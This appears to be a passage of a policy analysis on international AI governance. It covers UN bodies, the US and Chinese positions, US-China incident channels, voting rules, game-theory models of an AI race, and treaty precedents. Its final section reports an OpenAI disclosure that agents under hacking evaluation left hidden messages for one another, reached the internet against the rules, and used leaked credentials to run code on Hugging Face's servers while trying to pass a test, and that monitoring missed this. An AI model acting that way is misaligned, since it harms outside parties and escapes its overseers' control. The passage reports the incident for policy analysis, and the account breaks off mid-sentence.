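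The objection is hard to defend as a description of what the two bodies do. Neither can regulate anything, and AI plainly bears on two of the three missions the delegate named. The United States had proposed the Assembly's first AI resolution, and it did not formally object when members set up both bodies by consensus. The objection makes more sense if it is about what might come next. Findings can become norms and norms can become treaties, so a government that wants to avoid a treaty has a reason to resist early.

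R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that national governments struggle to keep up with AI and that international organisations might struggle even more. This is a fair concern, but it is a stronger argument against asking the UN to write detailed rules than against asking it to hold a meeting.

The United States opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected it at the Security Council in September 2025 and again at the Delhi summit in February 2026, where he said "we totally reject" it. According to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he complained that forums such as the Global Dialogue kept up an atmosphere of fear, and warned that controls adopted in the name of safety could make AI a tool of tyranny.

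The administration opposes giving the UN a general role in AI but will use it for a particular task it has chosen. The day before Kratsios spoke in New York, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the UN could play a constructive role in such projects. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* adds that American diplomats favoured cooperation with like-minded nations.

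China wants the UN to have that general role. Jia Guide, its ambassador in Geneva, told the Global Dialogue that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance and focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). Chinese officials have also warned that AI governance must not become a game for a club of rich countries.

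CSIS found China's position broadly consistent from the Bletchley summit onwards, which is some evidence that it is based on principle. But the position also serves China's interests very well. China usually works with the Group of 77, which has a majority in the General Assembly, and rules made by consensus would dilute American influence. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for such rules at the Security Council, and in the same speech he attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to American limits on chip exports.

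China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai a year later. (Asia Times counts 28 partner nations.) Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it need not compete with the UN. The United States and Europe also have their own clubs, but China regards the UN as the main channel and so has to explain why it needs another. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and said the organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments.

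No UN text on AI so far would have required China to give up much, so its support for these texts doesn't show whether it is acting on principle or out of self-interest. Its response to a UN measure that exposed Chinese models to outside testing would be better evidence. The closest thing to such a measure was September's call for control of frontier models, which China had not signed by the following day.

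Most other governments accept a UN role and argue about how it should work. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including close American allies such as Israel, Canada and the Republic of Korea. Britain's delegate, speaking separately, said trust in the Panel would depend on its independence and rigour, and urged its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, then publish those procedures. The advice was useful because governments had left the rules vague.

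Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member of the Panel, an expert nominated by Russia who, Ukraine's delegate said, helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The objection was about a conflict of interest, not the UN's mandate, and Ukraine was one of the 15 countries that joined the EU in welcoming the Panel.

Russia neither voted against the list nor abstained. Its sharpest objections have concerned military AI. In December 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only states to vote against an Assembly resolution that arranged talks in New York on autonomous weapons. Russia argued that the subject belonged in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, which allows Russia to block decisions.

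### Safety first or access first?

In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments put capacity-building ahead of safety, and the Group of 77 has a serious argument for doing so. Countries with little computing power and few engineers bear many of AI's risks and cannot test the systems they import. If countries with advanced AI write strict rules before others catch up, the rules may preserve their lead. In February, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the group and China, called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI. She added that well-governed AI could improve public services, education and health.

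The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference in July 2026 presents China's position. Xi Jinping opened the conference, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres. According to Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), participants wanted a balance between development and security, and urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI. The first recommendations are about innovation, use of AI across industry, open-source development, data and sustainability. The introduction describes the difficulties that AI brings as questions of ethics, data security and regulation, whereas at Bletchley China acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

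Chinese officials do consider AI safety. Participants in a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues observed that Chinese AI law now includes the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. They disagreed about whether policymakers in Beijing had already begun to take catastrophic risk seriously, or would do so before they saw evidence of human-level AI.

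The American government also appeals to developing countries. Kratsios argued in Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity that favoured growth. The United States offers developing countries American chips and models, and China offers them open models, so neither has much reason to tell them to slow down. Participants thought China's open models had done more for capacity-building than its diplomatic promises.

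After the American government held back Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, many partners wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Their worry makes Jia's argument about "digital sovereignty", which he defined as a country's right to choose its AI products without being forced to take sides, more persuasive. A government that has downloaded an open Chinese model cannot suddenly lose access to it. But access and safety conflict on this point, because nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

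In other areas, safety and access to AI conflict less than governments make it sound in speeches. The EU's delegate in Geneva argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, which makes access depend on safety. India, which emphasised AI's benefits when it hosted the Delhi summit, also acted quickly against the chatbot Grok over altered photographs of women.

### Human rights or sovereignty?

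The EU grounds its approach in international human rights law. Its delegate told the Dialogue that people's dignity, rights and freedoms should be at the centre of how AI is developed and used, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The reasoning is that AI can work as its operator intends and still do harm. For example, a facial-recognition system that never makes a mistake is more dangerous to a dissident than one that often does, and safety rules that only prevent accidents would not protect her from it.

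Governments that stress sovereignty worry about who will judge them. Most existing AI rules come from rich countries, and an international text on rights gives outsiders grounds to criticise how a state treats its own citizens. Sovereignty was also why developing countries wanted more influence over the Scientific Panel, and CSIS asked how undemocratic governments might use such influence.

Governments that demand "sovereignty" over AI can want opposite things, however. The American delegate invoked it in February to object to the Panel. China uses it to defend a country's freedom to buy Chinese products. Kratsios has offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American technology, while the EU is investing in computing power for its own.

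It is equally risky to infer too much from what governments leave out. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found that Japan and Türkiye, like the Group of 77 and China, did not refer to human rights in their Geneva statements. But Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is mainly about human rights. Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 in February, cited human rights law when it spoke for itself in Geneva. The bloc's omission probably reflects what its 134 governments could agree to say together.

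Governments can often set this dispute aside when they work on frontier safety. They can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen without sharing a view of free speech, but they would need a shared view to agree on limits to surveillance or on what counts as harmful output when a model discusses politics. A narrow agreement on severe risks would therefore be easier to reach, though it would leave out the harms that worry many human rights groups most.

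### Rules or competitive advantage?

The United States opposes strict rules partly because it thinks the worst risks are exaggerated. Kratsios described existential risk as an "ideological fixation". If he is right, a country that slows its companies down gives up its lead for nothing. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added that many international efforts promote burdensome regulation and that China has growing influence over them. As an alternative, an executive order that month proposed spreading American standards and governance models around the world along with American technology. The United States wants global standards, but it would rather export them with its products than negotiate them.

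Since then the same administration has taken several steps at home that safety advocates had asked for. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which frontier models deserve special attention. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It does not mention testing, and the only use it gives for the 30 days is deciding whether a model qualifies for special attention.

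On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including independent audits, and reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

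Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little harsh, because outside audits go beyond self-policing. But the companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, a company faces no penalty under it for ignoring the auditors' findings.

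The American objection may be partly to the forum, since the Accord suggests that it is not to safety practices as such. Independent checks on developers were also among the closing points of the safety discussion in Geneva, part of a process the United States calls overreach. Yet the administration has avoided general binding rules even at home, where no foreign government has a say. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but said the United States would not allow regulation that stifled it, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

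The administration appears to object to both the forum and binding rules, but to accept safety measures that it can design and withdraw by itself. Moving talks out of the UN would therefore remove only one of its objections. If the White House gave the Accord legal force, that would be the strongest sign yet that it objects more to the forum than to binding rules. It would also give American negotiators something to offer, since they could ask other countries to match a rule that American companies already followed.

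Competition also affects the governments most eager to regulate. The EU's delegate in Geneva warned against a race to the bottom, and in the same speech described an "AI-first approach" and new investment in supercomputers. This summer the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The delay shows that a government can support a rule and still fear being the only one to apply it. Britain and Japan have preferred voluntary arrangements, such as November's Paris declaration, to a law like the EU's.

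The rivalry has also led the United States to form a group of its own, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths among partner countries. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. They also feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would make AI governance look like a choice between two blocs.

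Pax Silica's membership suggests that many countries refuse to choose a side. Costa Rica and El Salvador both joined in June, although both had leading roles in the UN Dialogue. Kazakhstan also joined, and three weeks later its president was in Shanghai for Xi's speech. This is sensible for a middle-sized country, because it gets chips from one side, perhaps open models from the other, and a vote at the UN.

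### What the United States and China have agreed in talks

The two governments have more to discuss about AI than their UN speeches suggest. According to Brookings, both fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Edelman described talks between them as based on mutual interest without mutual trust, and compared them to American talks with the Soviet Union.

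The Biden administration held one official AI dialogue with China. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who works on China at Brookings, called it "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again, and their officials planned the first AI talks under Trump for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the delegations met just before the leaders did.

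At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

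The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. A warning within hours would let the hospital disconnect its systems and might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. A warning after two weeks of legal review would do neither. American officials would also have to tell their main rival about an American failure, so they would be tempted to decide that the incident was not serious enough to report.

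Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to go further. In a speech on 10 November, he said the United States and China would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods falls well short of agreeing on a test, but it would put American and Chinese evaluators in contact, which the international network of safety institutes does not do.

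Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing has not confirmed this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation against AI's security risks and wants AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how such an agreement would work.

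The talks have not reduced the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that keeping an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators thought Trump had wanted AI talks because he feared China was getting ahead. While they compete, the two governments seem able to discuss accidents but unlikely to agree to inspections.

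### Points on which the rivals have agreed

The United States and China have accepted more common language on AI than their quarrel over the UN implies.

| Text or agreement | What both governments accepted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI principles, 2019 | AI should be robust, secure and safe | How to test for this |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | What each country does about it |
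| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Testing before deployment, and ways to report flaws and incidents | Everything is subject to national circumstances |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Developing countries need help to build AI capacity | Frontier safety |
| Presidents' statement, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Verification |
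| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Security matters, and industry can lead with voluntary measures | Frontier risks |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments should alert each other to serious incidents | What counts as serious |

The Biden administration accepted four of these texts, but its successor has rejected the approach behind them, so they are weak evidence of what Washington would sign today. The last two entries are better evidence. The Delhi declaration requires little of Washington, and the incident channel involves a definite commitment, but only from two countries.

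Incident reporting is the most promising of these subjects because it has survived the change of government in Washington. It was in the American resolution of 2024, and it came back in 2026 as a direct line between Washington and Beijing. It also avoids most of the other disputes, because a government can report a failure without accepting the UN's authority over AI, giving up access to models, or endorsing anyone else's view of human rights. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and it would be reasonable to ask them for a written definition of a serious incident.

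## How do voting rules and incentives limit agreement?

Trump and Xi can define a serious incident without asking anyone else. If all UN members had to agree on the definition, much would depend on whether the procedure let one government block the agreement for everyone or only stay out of it.

### What one objector can block

| Procedure | What has to happen | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|
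| General Assembly vote | A majority of those voting agree, or two thirds on important questions | Vote no, lose, and ignore the recommendation |
| Strict consensus | Nobody formally objects | Block the whole text or any word in it |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members agree and no permanent member votes no | Block it, but only if it is a permanent member |
| Treaty | Each state ratifies for itself | Stay out; it can stop the others only if the treaty requires its ratification |
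| US ratification | Two thirds of the senators present agree | One senator can do little, but 34 can keep the country out |

In the General Assembly, consensus is only a habit, and any member can ask for a vote, as the United States did over the Scientific Panel. In some other forums consensus is the rule, and supporters of a text cannot call a vote when someone objects. Iran, North Korea and Syria used such a rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference in March 2013. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

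Governments could probably also outvote an objector in the Global Dialogue's consultations for 2027 if they had to. But "common understandings" that the United States or China voted against would not really be shared.

A permanent member of the Security Council can abstain without blocking a decision. It cannot veto decisions on procedural questions, such as whether to discuss a subject, so the United States could not have vetoed the Council's debates on AI.

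No government has to join a treaty, but one that stays out usually can't stop the treaty from taking effect for others. Negotiators sometimes give objectors a veto, either by mistake or because they see no alternative. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nearly 180 countries have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force after 30 years because nine of the 44 have not, including the United States, China and Russia. An AI treaty that required both American and Chinese ratification would let either country block it. Without that requirement, the first members might restrain themselves while the leading developers carried on.

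The US Senate is an obstacle even for treaties that require little of Americans. In December 2012 senators voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, which drew heavily on existing American law, but this was five votes short of the required two-thirds majority. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016. But a later president can leave just as easily, and Donald Trump has left that agreement twice.

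### Why both countries race

Procedures determine which governments can stop an agreement, and a simple game shows one reason they might want to. Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing frontier models. Each can either race or hold back by testing its models and delaying the dangerous ones. The numbers below rate each outcome, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
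| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises would not help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

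Now suppose the countries sign an agreement under which a country caught racing loses 2, perhaps because it can no longer buy certain chips. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, racing against a country that holds back is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, while holding back is worth 3. A country therefore does better by keeping the agreement when *p* is above one half.

Better verification can to some extent replace larger penalties, and vice versa. With a penalty of 4, a detection rate of one quarter would be enough to deter cheating, while a penalty of 1 would require certain detection. With a penalty below 1, even certain detection would not be enough. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because no UN body can impose a penalty on the United States or China against its will. The penalty would have to come from the other country, which could cut off trade or start racing again. This threat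 only works while the other country is itself keeping the agreement, because once both are racing, neither has much left to threaten.

### When the danger is shared

Racing might also be dangerous for everyone. Suppose there is no penalty, but if either country races, there is a 10% chance of an accident in which each loses 20. Each then has an expected loss of 2, which changes the results.

| | B holds back | B races |
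|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A no longer gains by cheating, since it gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, because it faces the danger either way and would fall behind if it held back. It is now stable for both countries to hold back, but also for both to race.

The problem is now trust. If A thinks the chance that B will hold back is *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* − (1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 1, and racing is worth 2*q*. A should hold back if *q* is at least one half. Visits, published test results and a working channel for warnings could be enough to persuade A to hold back, even without penalties. This version fits Edelman's phrase for the American talks with China, mutual interest without mutual trust.

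But both governments have to believe in the danger. If B thinks the expected loss is zero, it is still playing the first game and will race. A knows this, so A races too, no matter how worried it is. This is probably the best argument for shared scientific evidence. Believing in a modest danger is not enough, because the expected loss has to exceed 1, the amount a country gains by racing while the other holds back. The Scientific Panel found no reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so a government that wants to assume a low probability still can.

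### What the game leaves out

In the game, governments make all the choices, but companies do most of the actual AI development. A government could sign an agreement in good faith and then find that a company at home had broken it. The government would need domestic law and its own inspectors to keep its promise.

Adding countries makes restraint harder. If a third country is close behind and keeps racing, the first two may both lose by holding back. In a large group, each member is also tempted to leave the sacrifice to others, and the members have to agree on who will punish any member that cheats.

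The game also assumes that everyone knows the numbers. Real governments would be guessing at them, and inspectors would sometimes accuse an honest country. Uncertainty about where the danger begins may be especially harmful. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of volunteers contribute money to avoid a shared loss. The groups usually avoided the loss when they knew exactly how much they needed to contribute, but almost always contributed too little when the required amount was uncertain. Governments face similar uncertainty with AI, because nobody knows which capability would make a catastrophe likely.

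Finally, the countries in this game play only once. Suppose instead that each round has an even chance of being followed by another, and that once a country cheats, both race in every later round. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 in each of two expected rounds, or 6. Cheating is worth 4 in the first round and 2 in the one expected round after it, which is also 6. If the chance of another round is any higher, both can hold back without an outside penalty, as long as each can see what the other did. But a government may expect that the first country to reach some level of AI will win a permanent lead, in which case it expects no later round where cheating could be punished.

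### Strict duties or many members

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars have concluded from this that enforcement matters less than people think. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that governments often comply because the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper an agreement is, the more a government can gain by breaking it, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

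The game gives the same result. If a strict treaty raises the gain from cheating from 1 to 3, a penalty of 2 will not deter anyone, even if inspectors catch every cheat.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett studied which countries would join a treaty. No world government can enforce one, so countries must find it in their own interest both to join and to comply. In his models, this often leaves a choice between a strict treaty with few members and a weak one with many, and the weak one is sometimes better. For example, ten countries cutting their pollution by 40 units each would achieve a total cut of 400 units, while 100 countries cutting 5 units each would achieve 500.

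For frontier AI, which countries join a treaty matters more than how many do. The United States and China have most of the computing power, so a strict treaty between those two alone could in principle achieve most of what a global one would. But they also have the most to gain by racing.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) suggests a way to ease the trade-off. The governments that want the most cooperation should start alone, set strict terms, and admit others as they become willing to accept those terms. If everyone joins at the beginning, the least willing members help to set the terms. This is a good argument for a small group on AI safety, but a group that starts without either leading country will have little AI development to restrain among its members.

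Some UN officials have given up on strict, universal rules for now. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, told a panel in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker. In other fields, attempts at such frameworks have had more varied results.

| Agreement or talks | How governments decided | Membership | Result so far |
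|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Strict consensus | 128 parties to the parent convention | No treaty; talks continue until 2028 |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Willing states negotiated, with voting allowed | About 160, without the United States, Russia or China | Over 55 million stockpiled mines destroyed |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Vote of 122 to 1, with one abstention | More than 70, none with nuclear weapons | No warheads dismantled |
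| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Negotiation that included the leading producers | All UN members | About 99% of the controlled chemicals phased out |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Consensus, after a committee vote | None; not yet open for signature | Not in force |

### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human making the final decision. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, began holding informal meetings about them in 2014 and set up an expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their review conference in December 2021, they agreed only to keep talking, Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. The experts then spent three years working on elements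 of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. They adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair said in a United Nations transcript.

The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority backed a proposal to finish a protocol by 2028. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, but his account of the drafts is specific:

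- The original proposal was to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol.
- By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon negotiators tried a "framework protocol", which would mainly spell out existing law.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open.
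- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The majority made repeated concessions but still needed Russia to agree to each new version. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Under strict consensus, a government content with the present situation has little reason to compromise, because it gets what it wants if the talks fail.

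Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from Russia and other large arms producers, including the United States. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States but describes only Russia as refusing the last compromises.

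The result has some value. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments now have to work on an instrument, whereas the experts had to work only on its elements. The convention's members also agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army depended on them. Consensus can produce a strict rule if no powerful government badly wants what the rule forbids.

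Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, favours talks in the General Assembly, where one country could not block the outcome. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty succeeded this way. The campaign would probably get a treaty, but Russia and the United States could decline to join it.

### Two bans without the major military powers

Campaigners against landmines had the same experience with the same convention. Its members agreed in May 1996 to restrict the weapons but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister invited willing governments to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The governments wrote the treaty outside the convention, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December 1997, 14 months after the invitation. It entered into force in March 1999.

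For years the ban seemed to influence even countries that had not joined. Few governments still used the mines openly, and most trade in them stopped. Then Russia, which is not a member, used them on a large scale in Ukraine. The United States, also not a member, approved sending mines to Ukraine in November 2024, although Ukraine had joined the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026, responding as a country in the game does when it sees the other one racing.

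Governments wrote the nuclear ban in a similar way. They adopted it at a UN conference in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021 after 50 ratifications. None of the nine nuclear-armed states and almost none of their allies took part in the negotiations. Supporters argue that the treaty makes nuclear weapons less respectable and discourages banks from financing them. That may matter in the long run, but its members had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas the landmine treaty could achieve something without the major powers because its members had millions of mines.

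Without the United States and China, an AI treaty that mainly limited the training of frontier models would be like the nuclear ban, because its members would have little such training to stop. Members could instead regulate things they control, such as which models companies may sell to their hospitals and banks, which would make the treaty more like the landmine ban. That would leave out the risks from models inside American and Chinese laboratories, but it could still be worth doing.

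### How the ozone treaty changed the incentives

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. The treaty took effect in January 1989. It needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption. A small country therefore couldn't delay the treaty by refusing to ratify it, and the first members knew that the treaty would also bind most of the market.

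Negotiators could do the same for AI with shares of computing power, but they would have to choose the threshold carefully. On the Scientific Panel's figures for 2025, the United States has 75% and China 15%. If the treaty needed two thirds of computing power to take effect, it would require the United States but not China. With a threshold above 85%, either country could block it.

The treaty's members also gave other countries economic reasons to join. They banned trade in CFCs with non-members, and later imports of products that contained them, so each country that joined left non-members with a smaller market. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay their additional costs, which has since spent more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett considers the trade measures essential because they reduced what a country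 gained by staying out, so the treaty could be strict and still attract nearly every country.

No single member can block tighter limits either. If members cannot agree, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all members. They have always agreed without using this power, perhaps partly because every objector knows it exists. Any AI treaty that limits computing power would need a similar rule, because the limit would quickly go out of date.

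The ozone negotiators had several advantages that negotiators on AI lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and they were developing substitutes. The United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even if others did nothing, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action, and emissions fell. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, and a government that wants the most capable model has no harmless substitute for it.

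Trade measures would transfer best to AI, since so few companies can make advanced chips. They would work only if the governments that control the supply were members. The United States already restricts chip exports to China for its own reasons, so it would have to offer to relax those restrictions in return for Chinese restraint.

### A pandemic agreement nobody can sign yet

Governments started work on a pandemic treaty in late 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, a day after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Russia, Italy, Israel and Poland were among the states that abstained, IISD reported. The United States was already leaving the WHO and completed its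 withdrawal in January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

Members reached agreement partly by specifying that the WHO gains no authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or changes to national law. They also postponed the hardest question, which is what countries where an outbreak begins will get for sharing samples and genetic data quickly, as they are supposed to do. Those countries want a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, but members left the details to an annex. No country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex, and after that it will need 60 ratifications.

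WHO member states had hoped to adopt the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing in May 2026, but they now aim for May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). When talks resumed this November, Algeria, speaking for the African governments, said that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits had to be on an equal footing. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) explains that these governments want countries or regions to keep control of samples and data, so that a manufacturer would have to sign a contract before using them. In response to the argument that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway, Pakistan's delegate said that countries would share quickly only if they could see what they would get in return.

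The WHO's assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, as Buder points out in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, so voting rules are not the obstacle there. But if the majority outvoted the countries with large vaccine makers, those countries could refuse to ratify, and their companies might have no duty to share anything. The majority therefore has to keep negotiating with those countries. Governments that want access to frontier models or chips would be in the same position if they outvoted the United States.

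Negotiators on AI could also be tempted to sign a general text and leave inspections or access to chips for later. The ozone negotiators did something similar in 1985, but their framework was a separate treaty that could take effect without the cuts. The pandemic negotiators made the whole agreement wait for its annex. The wait has delayed the less disputed parts by at least a year and a half, but it protects developing countries, which would have less to bargain with if they had already promised to share their samples.

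## How would each route handle the same AI incident, and can they be combined?

The pandemic negotiators are still arguing over the terms for sharing samples of a new virus between countries. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a warning that an agent has escaped from a test. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such warnings to give in the summer of 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment without direct internet access. It had left off the safeguards it uses in public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

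OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a software store on OpenAI's network. In late May an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not realise what the messages meant. The security team rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Two days later one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, and agents went on to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day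 before the break-in.

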